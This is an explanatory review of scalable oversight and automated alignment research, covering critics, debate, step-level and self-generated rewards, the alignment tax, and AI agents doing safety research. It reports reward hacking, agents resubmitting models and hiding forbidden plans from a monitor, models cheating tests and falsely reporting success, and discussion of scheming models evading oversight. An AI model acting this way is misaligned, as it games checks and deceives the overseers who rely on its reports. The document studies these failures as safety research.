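To train a critic, the researchers needed code with known mistakes, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, it was easier for them to tell a critique that had found it from one that only sounded thorough. The researchers used RLHF to train the critic on these rankings.

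On code with naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example. The model invented more problems than people did, but people who worked with it wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and invented fewer problems than the model alone.

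McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless". Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Other contractors, who re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of this difference is selection, since the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and some contractors may have deferred to the critic. But the critic probably found real mistakes that the first raters had missed, mostly on tasks unrelated to code.

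McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether better ratings lead to a better or safer model, because training a separate model for the comparison would have been too expensive. They assume that better ratings do, but note that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own, which might make the final model worse.

CriticGPT still has a better claim to be oversight research than most of this work, because the experiment measured how well people judge. It was also a capability advance, since by a rough estimate a model without this training would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to match it at finding bugs. Attackers can use a bug finder too. McAleese and colleagues didn't think CriticGPT was good enough to change cybersecurity, but they were judging one model in 2024.

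They distinguish scalable oversight, which improves the human judge, from self-correction, which improves the model's own answers. The difference is in how a critic is used, and the same critic can serve both purposes. A developer can send its comments straight back to the model that wrote the code, without a human rater, much as in the first stage of Constitutional AI.

### Debate

A single critic may mislead the person it advises. Debate adds a second model that argues the other side, in the hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend.

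Early results were mixed. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant answered questions better than either the assistant or people working alone. That was encouraging for AI help in general, but the first short debates didn't make judges more accurate when they had only partial access to the text, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Debate did better in a 2023 study where debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. There it beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then trained a small Llama model to win debates, and judges became more accurate as the debaters improved.

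*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate as a source of training rewards, with a weaker model judging a stronger one on mathematics. Ordinary training against such a judge tends to produce reward hacking, where the model's scores rise because it exploits the judge's weaknesses. Debate reduced reward hacking, but it needed more training steps to reach its best accuracy, which remained below what training on known correct answers achieved. The researchers still expect debaters to learn to fool the judge unless developers add restrictions.

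It isn't clear how well debate works when the judge is also a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports using it to label a stronger model's answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debate helped human judges but not weaker models, though each human participant judged only one debate. If that result holds up, a developer who replaces human judges with a small model to save money could lose most of the benefit of debate.

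Debate has probably done little for capability so far. When a company can check answers automatically, doing so gives better results than debate for less money. Debate would be most useful on questions that no program can check, including value judgements, but researchers mostly test it on questions whose answers they already know. There is therefore too little evidence to say how much safety it adds.

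### Checking each step

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Process supervision addresses this by grading each step of a solution, whereas outcome supervision grades only the result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) compared the two on competition mathematics.

Human labellers read solutions written by a model and marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A reward model learned to estimate the chance that each step was right, and the estimates were multiplied to score the whole solution. Four steps at 95% each give a score of 0.81, but if one drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.09.

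Lightman and colleagues then generated many solutions to each test problem and used the reward model to choose one. The chosen solution had the correct final answer on 78.2% of 500 problems. On a separate set of recent exam questions, accuracy was 72.9% with the step-based reward model, 63.8% with one trained only on final answers, and 61.3% when taking the most common answer.

Process supervision used more human supervision than outcome supervision, because people had to label the steps, while a program can check final answers in mathematics. Lightman and colleagues argued that these labels also made the method "inherently safer", because it rewards reasoning that people have approved. They concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning the safer method also performs better.

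*Let's Verify Step by Step* was mainly a capability advance, with a safety argument it didn't test. It measured only performance, by scoring the final answers of the chosen solutions, and never used the step scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. It didn't test whether such training would make a model's reasoning more honest, or its behaviour safer outside mathematics. The safety argument does have some support from a 2022 study the paper cites, in which process supervision on school mathematics reduced correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

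Later work undermined that argument by removing the human labellers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, a method in which a model completes a partly finished solution several times. If six of eight completions reach the known answer, the latest step scores 0.75. This is much cheaper than human labelling, but the score measures how often a step leads to the right answer. Nobody has approved the reasoning, so the original reason for calling step checking safer no longer applies.

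DeepSeek also tried step-level reward models while developing R1, and abandoned them. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning or to decide whether one is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labeling doesn't scale. The company also found that training against a step-level reward model leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the reward model to fix this takes more resources.

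DeepSeek's result is consistent with OpenAI's. Lightman and colleagues tested how well step-checking models choose among finished solutions, and DeepSeek agrees that they do this well. It found that they weren't worth the extra computation when used to train a model.

*VeriGate* (2026) shows how that training can fail. Rewarding a model for step scores alone raised the scores quickly but hardly changed the number of correct final answers. The model learned to write tidy, step-by-step solutions that contained basic errors. *VeriGate* therefore uses step scores only when checking the final answers gives no training signal, for example because every attempt failed. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned step judge with programmed checks on each step. These should be harder to fool, but they can only enforce rules that someone has managed to write as code.

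### The model as its own judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, went further and had a single model write answers and grade them. They argued that superhuman AI will need superhuman feedback, and that a reward model trained on human ratings and then frozen may be unable to provide it.

The researchers began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples and a smaller set of example gradings. Each round after that had three steps.

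1. **Answer.** The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. **Grade.** The same model scores each answer out of five, using a rubric that people wrote. It does this three times and averages the scores.
3. **Train.** The researchers pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and train the model to prefer the better one. The improved model then does the answering and grading in the next round.

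GPT-4 compared the self-rewarding model's answers with those of a stronger OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo. The self-rewarding model won 9.94% of comparisons before the first round of self-training, 15.38% after it and 20.44% after the second. Its grading also improved slightly, with its agreement with people about which of two answers was better rising from 78.7% to 81.7%.

The human-written rubric seems to have mattered more than the self-training. Yuan and colleagues compared two rubrics in a preliminary test on a model without the grading examples. Agreement with human rankings was 65.1% with the rubric they chose and 26.6% with the other. Presumably the second rubric produced many tied scores, but the difference is far larger than the three points gained from self-training. So people still convey their intent through a page of instructions, and small changes to those instructions have large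 effects.

The average answer also more than doubled in length over the two rounds. Judges often prefer longer answers, so some of the improvement may have come from learning their preferences. Mathematics and logical reasoning barely improved. Yuan and colleagues describe the method as "self-alignment", but their experiment is evidence of a capability gain. They left safety evaluation to future work and only suggested that a better judge might one day catch more safety problems.

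Later versions tried to make the judge better. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps, because earlier versions did poorly in mathematics. It also describes a variant in which the model grades its own gradings. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies an especially simple version mathematically. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

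reward = log(probability the model gives the answer)

If the model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.2, training makes the first even more likely. This can bring out knowledge the model already has, much like unsupervised elicitation. But the reward adds no information about what people want beyond what the model has already learned, and it favors confident answers equally whether or not they are correct.

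### Automatic checkers

A model cannot raise its score by flattering a program that checks its answers. Such checks, known as verifiable rewards, have largely replaced learned judges in training for mathematics and programming. *LongZero* (2026) calls training on them the standard recipe for reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the experiment that made the method famous. DeepSeek took a pretrained model and gave it questions with known answers, without showing it any worked solutions. The model attempted each question 16 times, and a program checked the final answers or ran the code against tests. A second reward, with equal weight, encouraged it to put its reasoning and its answer in the right places. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the others on the same question:

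advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the reward depends only on correctness and four of the 16 attempts are right. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes whatever the model did in the correct attempts more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

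The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition. It learned to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. Its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek then produced the released model, R1, using examples of readable reasoning, further training on verifiable rewards, and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

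| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Chat answers, judged by a model (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero was almost as good at mathematics as R1 but much worse at giving people what they asked for. Verifiable rewards had taught R1-Zero to succeed at the task, but DeepSeek needed other training to make R1 better at meeting people's requests.

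Without a filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts more than twice as often as DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base. The R1 report doesn't isolate the cause, so this doesn't prove that reasoning training made the model less safe, but it does show that better reasoning didn't automatically bring safety.

DeepSeek presents verifiable rewards as a way to improve reasoning. This is capability research, and DeepSeek makes little claim otherwise. People still choose the questions and write the tests. A weak test can also teach a model the wrong behaviour, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues found when they based rewards only on whether programs passed the easiest tests.

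For tasks such as writing, where no reliable check exists, DeepSeek used human-made examples and short training against learned judges. It used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training with them risked reward hacking. This casts doubt on whether verifiable rewards can replace human judgement generally, since they work best where people already know how to recognise success. Scalable oversight is mostly about work that people don't know how to judge.

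### Tasks the model sets itself

Training with verifiable rewards still requires a supply of questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model invent programming puzzles and solve them, so people didn't have to supply the questions. They worried that good human-made questions would run out, and that a superintelligent system might learn little from them.

There are three kinds of puzzle. The model must predict a program's output from the program and its input, find an input that makes a given program produce a given output, or write a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. In each case Python runs the code and checks the answer.

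The model also earns a reward for setting useful puzzles, based on how often it solves them. If it solves a puzzle in two of eight attempts, the reward for setting it is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. Puzzles it always or never solves earn nothing. This pushes the model towards puzzles that are hard but possible.

After further training on only code puzzles, one model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) gained an average of 10.9 points in mathematics, and a version already specialised in code gained 15.2. Larger models gained more. On mathematics and coding combined, the method beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples by an average of 1.8 points.

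Zhao and colleagues also reported an "uh-oh moment", when a Llama model occasionally produced worrying chains of thought during this training. They called for more work on safety, but their method did nothing to discourage such thoughts, because Python checks only whether an answer is correct and not the reasoning behind it. *Absolute Zero* is therefore a capability advance, although it also drew attention to a safety problem.

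People still chose Python, the three kinds of puzzle and the rule for difficulty, and the model had already learned from human writing. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) removes the human writing. One model writes programs, and another starts from random weights and learns to predict their output. The second model gets steadily better at predicting natural data that it never trained on. People still design the training and supply the data for measuring progress.

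Other successors keep the self-set tasks but drop the independent check. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes several. SPICE writes questions and reference answers from existing documents, which at least ties them to something outside the model. Agent0 has the model answer its own questions repeatedly and treats the most common answer as correct, so if nine of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, training rewards it.

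*G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) combines the roles of setting tasks, solving them and judging the results. Writing can't be checked by running code, so these systems again rely on learned judgements. They therefore have the main weakness of self-rewarding models and lack the independent check that made *Absolute Zero* persuasive.

### The negative alignment tax

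Several of these methods make models more useful, which some researchers see as an advantage for safety. An alignment tax gives companies a reason to skip safety work. If a safer method also performs better, the tax is negative, and even a company that cares only about profit will want to use it. *Alignment Tax* similarly argues that if there were no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system.

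*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that researchers have been too quick to assume that safe AI must cost more. It also reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. The respondents' own work may advance both, so their opinions are weak evidence about its effects.

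*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* argues that companies can only choose from the methods they know about. A researcher who discovers a safe and profitable method and tells companies about it can therefore change what those companies do without persuading them to care about safety.

One could reply that companies look for profitable methods anyway. If they would have found this one within a year, the researcher has brought both the safety benefit and the capability gain forward by at most a year.

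The strength of this reply depends on what the method replaces. Suppose a company already plans to use a training method that adds 10 points of performance and produces reasoning that nobody can follow. If a researcher finds another method that adds 11 points and keeps the reasoning readable, the company switches, and its training becomes safer with only one extra point of capability. But if the company had no such method before, the discovery adds all 11 points, and the safety benefit has to outweigh a much larger acceleration.

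A performance gain from safety research also doesn't show that safe AI is easier to build than dangerous AI. *Here are some different things you might have clustered as “alignment tax”*, a comment on the original post, separates the two claims. Alignment work may make AI more useful on average while the nearest safe form of advanced AI remains harder to build than the nearest dangerous one. Defenders of the negative tax accept this and say they are interested in methods that would make the safe route the best one for people who want the most capable AI.

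Few methods clearly meet that standard. Another reply to *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes a system that predicts the consequences of its actions before acting. The same design can check whether an action will work and whether it is ethical. The ethical check adds a little time, so the safe version still has a small positive tax even though the underlying technique improves capability. Critics such as CriticGPT have a similar problem, because a company can keep the critic and drop the human judge.

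Process supervision is the best test so far, because Lightman and colleagues explicitly claimed that it had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. They expected this to encourage adoption, and hoped that adoption would bring safety benefits. But researchers then automated the step labels, which removed the human approval that was supposed to make the method safe, and DeepSeek dropped step-level rewards when checking final answers worked better. Other companies may have made different choices, but a company that adopts a safer method only because it performs well has no reason to keep it once something else performs better.

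Companies do sometimes accept a positive tax. When R1's reasoning mixed languages, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one, even though its tests showed that this slightly reduced performance. People can see when a model switches between English and Chinese and will complain, but they are much less likely to notice when its written reasoning misrepresents how it reached the answer.

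## Handing safety research to AI systems

A developer who replaces human raters with a model still needs researchers to choose the experiments and interpret the results. AI systems are starting to do that work too. The case for having them do safety research has three premises.

1. AI systems will speed up capability research whether or not safety researchers use them.
2. Safety research needs much of the same labour, such as reading papers, writing code and running experiments.
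3. Once AI systems can do this work as well as experts, they will produce far more of it than people can.

If all three are true, safety benefits when AI systems become good at safety research early. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) suggests that whether people deal with AI risks in time depends largely on how early AI systems reach this point relative to when they gain high-risk capabilities.

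A made-up example shows why the timing has to be relative. Suppose that AI systems, once they are good enough at safety research, make it go ten times as fast as it does with people working alone.

| | AI good enough from | Danger arrives | Months' worth of research before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special effort | Month 22 | Month 24 | 42 |
| Earlier start, no acceleration | Month 20 | Month 24 | 60 |
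| Earlier start, danger one month sooner | Month 20 | Month 23 | 50 |
| Earlier start, danger two months sooner | Month 20 | Month 22 | 40 |

Starting two months earlier adds 18 months' worth of research, but the gain disappears if the same effort brings the danger forward by about 1.8 months. The example also assumes that AI systems speed up all safety research equally. So far, the evidence that they can do safety research well comes from problems scored by a benchmark.

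### Automated fixes for known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and mostly worked on open models with two to seven billion parameters. They tackled ten failures one at a time, including sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user believes something else), deception under pressure, giving in to jailbreaks, seeking power and making claims that a source doesn't support.

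For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum. Each agent chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks for that failure:

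share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks would score zero, even though its ordinary average is 50%. An agent therefore couldn't score well by fixing one kind of jailbreak and ignoring the others.

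The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which a model plays out conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results didn't generalize.

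These are real but partial safety gains on the failures tested. In Chen and colleagues' comparisons for sycophancy, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap. The agents also relied heavily on known ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a published technique by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

### What the capability check could detect

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions. They acknowledge that a method could still harm abilities they didn't measure, such as programming or completing long tasks.

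The check is also lenient. A method failed only if the trained model's entire error range lay below the original model's. On a 500-question test where the original model got 70% right, each range would extend about four points above and below the score, so the trained model could score nearly eight points lower and still pass.

More importantly for differential progress, the check detects only capability losses. It can show that a safety method has a low alignment tax, but a method that made the model much more capable would also pass. Hendrycks and Mazeika's externality test would require researchers to report those gains too.

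The research procedure isn't specific to safety either. If someone replaced the sycophancy benchmarks with programming tests, the same agents could search for ways to improve a model's programming. Chen and colleagues published their code, although large laboratories probably have similar systems already.

### Agents against 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had already written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

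The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, which is a large part of research. There were also only about four human ideas for each failure, compared with roughly 150 scored agent methods. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and a typical score was off by three points, the top-scoring one would look about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues mention both problems and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

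They also started 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests the agents didn't need help choosing a method, but it doesn't show that they could have managed without people, who had already chosen the failures, checked the benchmarks and written the rules. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

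A second monitor looked for cheating and found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to hide from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden. None of the 39 became a reported method. But the reviewer that confirmed each case was also Opus 4.8, so it may share the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

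They also tried using a current model to align a stronger one, which is closer to what a laboratory would eventually need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet used only about 2,400 examples, made from templates and public datasets, whereas Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat.

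If that result held up, it would greatly reduce the need for human supervision and also be a commercial gain. But Sonnet had been tuning its data against the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the early model had already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten failures and provides little evidence about alignment overall.

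### When nobody can reliably grade the work

The word "well-characterized" in the paper's title is an important restriction. The blog version leaves it out of the title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and says that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. But fallible humans still have to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

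Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that automation is most likely to fail at such decisions. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't write down exactly how. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

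In one plan, each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. Before every handover, the agents and their human colleagues estimate the probability that the next model is scheming. Nobody can measure this directly, because releasing a dangerous model to see what it does would risk the harm that the estimate is meant to prevent. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how well it applies to the new model.

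Even if every piece of evidence is sound, people or agents can combine it badly. Suppose a new model initially has a 50% chance of being a schemer. Ten papers each report a reassuring result, which an honest model would always produce and a scheming model would produce half the time. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a scheming model would pass every test if that assumption is wrong. The chance of scheming is then about 9%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a large number of good papers can justify far less confidence than it seems to.

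Human researchers make this mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI agents, because copies of one model share the same training and can produce more papers than anyone can review carefully. And training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents can make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

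None of this requires sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues set that possibility aside and point to ordinary unreliability in current models. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors now, but may not be able to when the work is harder.

Scientists usually recover from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and then special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get that chance if an overconfident assessment leads a company to deploy a dangerous model.

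The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues as a reason for choosing failures that already had benchmarks, and say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. But work that can be benchmarked is mixed with work that is hard to supervise. Even an agent that is only running tests has to decide which behaviour to look for and how to interpret a strange result. In Anthropic's April 2026 weak-to-strong study, agents nearly maximised a clear score, but not all of their methods transferred.

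Bowkis and colleagues make an argument without running an experiment, so they don't show how often AI-written research will mislead reviewers. As remedies, they consider training agents on easier tasks, in the hope that the skill generalizes, and using scalable oversight methods such as debate. Neither is proven for this purpose. A laboratory therefore can't rely on automated research to supply these methods later, because it needs them, or something as good, before it can trust that research.

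### The same labour applied to capability

Capability research is easier to automate than alignment research. Researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark, change something and repeat. A failed attempt wastes computing power but doesn't usually do lasting harm. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers lack such direct feedback. Chen and colleagues concede that their 30-minute training runs won't be enough to address failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

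AI agents are also better suited to this kind of work. Cooper and colleagues cite the early 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts, but it also noted anecdotes suggesting that agents were exceptionally strong on problems where they could easily check their progress and try many approaches.

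Much capability research fits that description, which supports the premise that AI will speed it up anyway but doesn't show by how much. Safety research would then have to speed up to keep pace. If capability progress that used to take twelve months took six, safety researchers working at their old speed would get half as much done before the next dangerous threshold. AI can make up the difference on work with clear scores, but much less of it on the fuzzy tasks Bowkis and colleagues describe, which may take up a growing share of the time.

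One response is to let safety researchers use the new AI labour first. Anthropic plans to wait before using new frontier models for capability research, which would briefly give them that head start. Another response is to change what the models are good at.

### Advancing only the skills that safety needs

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, of the non-profit Redwood Research, support changing the mix of skills. Their post *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a developer who is short of time and hands nearly all research and strategy to AI systems. It recommends handing this work to models only slightly more capable than the work requires, because weaker models are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme.

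The minimum capability needed to hand over safety research depends on a model's weakest necessary skill. Companies have strong reasons to improve programming, but less reason to improve judgement on messy questions with little feedback, such as which safety problems a new kind of training might cause. If judgement lags, the developer has to keep training more capable models until it catches up.

Suppose safety research requires a score of 70 in conceptual reasoning, and a model's conceptual score is always 20 points below its general capability. The developer can't hand the research to the model until its general capability reaches 90. Halving the gap to 10 points would let the developer do so at 80, when the model is less able to deceive its overseers.

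This works only if the developer stops at 80. A company that trains until a fixed date will end up with a model that has the same general capability and better conceptual reasoning, which might make it better at scheming. A company that never hands over its research also gains less, because human checking will limit how much of the models' work it can use.

Redwood Research acknowledges in its post that making models more useful in general would clearly speed up AI progress, and prefers to improve narrower skills such as philosophy. It considers a rushed handover hugely risky and would much rather gain more time. It tentatively estimates that well-prepared AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks, but this assumes that the initial handover went well.

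### Measuring conceptual reasoning

Cooper and colleagues at Redwood Research and Anthropic combined three benchmarks into an index that measures conceptual reasoning. They define this as reasoning about questions where evidence is limited and no practical check exists, so people have to rely heavily on argument.

The largest benchmark, with 60% of the weight, contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk. Models rate the arguments and score well if their ratings agree with those of experts. Another benchmark tests consistency. For example, a model shouldn't give two claims a higher probability of both being true than it gives either one alone. The third has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, many involving an agent that interacts with near-copies of itself.

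Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6. Random guessing scores 0, and Cooper and colleagues estimate a practical ceiling of about 91. Scores for each laboratory's most capable model had risen at a roughly constant rate since late 2024.

That trend makes conceptual reasoning look less neglected than Redwood's argument suggests, since models have been improving steadily at it anyway. It also suggests that the skill tends to rise with general capability, though there is some evidence that it doesn't always. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many other tests but didn't beat Opus 5 on this index. However, Opus 5 had to answer the questions that Fable 5 refused, so the comparison is imperfect.

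The argument ratings also reintroduce the problem of relying on human judges. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments. A group of four to six raters also rated about 50 of them, then discussed them for seven or eight hours in total. The raters agreed with each other more than people agreed with models, but experts who agree can still share a mistake. A model trained on such ratings might learn which arguments this group finds convincing rather than how to reason well.

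### The objections

A critic of this agenda, writing on LessWrong, argues that the same weaknesses in models hold back both safety and capability research. Models have poor judgement, handle messy concepts badly and are unreliable when there is no right answer to check against. A model that overcame these weaknesses would be better at both alignment and inventing new architectures. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* similarly argues that if disaster is most likely to come from plausible but mistaken AI work, rather than from scheming, safety and capability researchers both want AI systems to make fewer such mistakes.

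The critic also worries that techniques spread beyond their original use. Asking a model to "think step by step" looked like a harmless way to get better answers, but it worked on many kinds of problem and helped inspire today's reasoning models. A laboratory that sees a new technique improve a model's work in philosophy will try it on other tasks too.

Any resulting acceleration hurts work that needs calendar time, including the serial research Soares has in mind. AI labour can make up for some of the lost time, but the critic doubts that it would much help people trying to pass laws or negotiate a pause. Companies lobbying against those people would also have the best models and the most computing power.

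The critic's last objection is that a lack of trust may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of skill. Current models can be sycophantic and dishonest, and stronger ones may have worse problems. An AI that is brilliant at alignment research is of limited use to a developer who can't tell whether it is honest. Conceptual skill will probably improve as models get more capable, but trustworthiness may not, so the critic would rather work on trustworthiness directly. The critic argues that the agenda takes unnecessary risks when other projects look equally promising, but doesn't claim to know that it does more harm than good.

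williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, goes further, arguing that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what makes current AI systems safe. On this view, models are already somewhat misaligned, but they don't think coherently enough about their own goals to act on it. Improving their conceptual reasoning could turn scattered bad tendencies into a plan. Supporters of the agenda take this seriously. In a passage that williawa quotes, they call the effect on scheming "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but expect safety research to benefit more.

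It's hard to say who is right, since neither side has measured the effect. A model also needs other abilities to scheme successfully, such as reasoning without leaving a visible trace and evading monitors, and getting better at philosophy may not improve those. But williawa's objection applies directly to Redwood's main reason for handing over to weaker models, which is that they are less likely to scheme. If conceptual reasoning produces scheming, a generally weaker model with strong conceptual reasoning may not be the safer choice.

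### The redundancy argument

A member of Oesterheld and Cooper's group, which builds data for training and testing these skills, replied to the LessWrong critic in the comments. The member accepted that some of the work will spill over into general capability, but argued that this hardly matters because companies already push general skills so hard. If a philosophy dataset happens to make a model slightly better at AI research, it duplicates work that far larger teams are already doing.

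MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, makes the related concession that many of the skills that would help with safety also cause AI risk, and that companies work on them by default. Its agenda therefore has to focus on the remaining skills.

The reply adds that training on a small amount of narrow data usually doesn't transfer far. Capability researchers have told the group that its philosophy data is too distant from the tasks customers care about to help much. Step-by-step reasoning and instruction training did generalize widely, but the reply treats these as exceptions. Its example is a speaker of Ainu, a language with very few living speakers, who could greatly improve a model's Ainu without making it any better at mathematics.

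For the same reason, the reply favors building datasets over developing new training techniques. The group could record philosophers' discussions, or do the routine work of adapting AI feedback to philosophical questions. A new general technique would be more likely to spread, and companies would probably discover it anyway.

The reply on trust is that current models are aligned well enough for extra skill to be useful. The example given is Claude Opus 5.5, which is much more helpful for empirical alignment research than the older Opus 4.1. This is a fair answer for work that people can still check, but it's less convincing for a full handover, where people would rely on the model's judgement because they couldn't check its work.

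The redundancy argument also has a gap, acknowledged in the reply itself, because it covers only skills that companies are already trying to improve. A dataset could accidentally help models with something dangerous, such as finding flaws in the systems meant to control them. If no company was working on that skill, the outsiders' effect could be large.

### Tractable, overlapping and harmless?

The LessWrong critic thinks supporters hold three beliefs that don't fit together: that outsiders can make real progress on conceptual reasoning, that conceptual reasoning overlaps with capability, and that outsiders can't speed up capability because companies have already made all the easy gains. If easy gains remain in conceptual reasoning, the overlap means some should remain in capability too.

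The beliefs are compatible if the overlap is only partial. Suppose a project improves a model's moral philosophy by ten points, nine from material specific to philosophy and one from better general reasoning, and the company would have found the general improvement itself a week later. The project was tractable and overlapped with capability, but its only effect on capability was to bring one point forward by a week. The critic would be right if nine of the ten points came from general reasoning improvements that the company had missed.

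The proportions probably depend on how broad the target is. Ainu is a narrow skill, and questions about what is morally right may be fairly narrow too, because the answers don't help anyone predict which training run will work. But Cooper and colleagues want models to reason better wherever evidence is limited and people have to rely on argument. That describes much of the judgement involved in choosing a research direction, including in capability research.

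Supporters hope that conceptual reasoning will transform safety research, which requires it to be a broad skill, but they also claim that it won't speed up capability progress, which requires it to be narrow. The redundancy argument is persuasive for a dataset on decision theory or moral philosophy. It is much weaker for a project that tries to give models good research judgement in general, and such a project would also help safety most.

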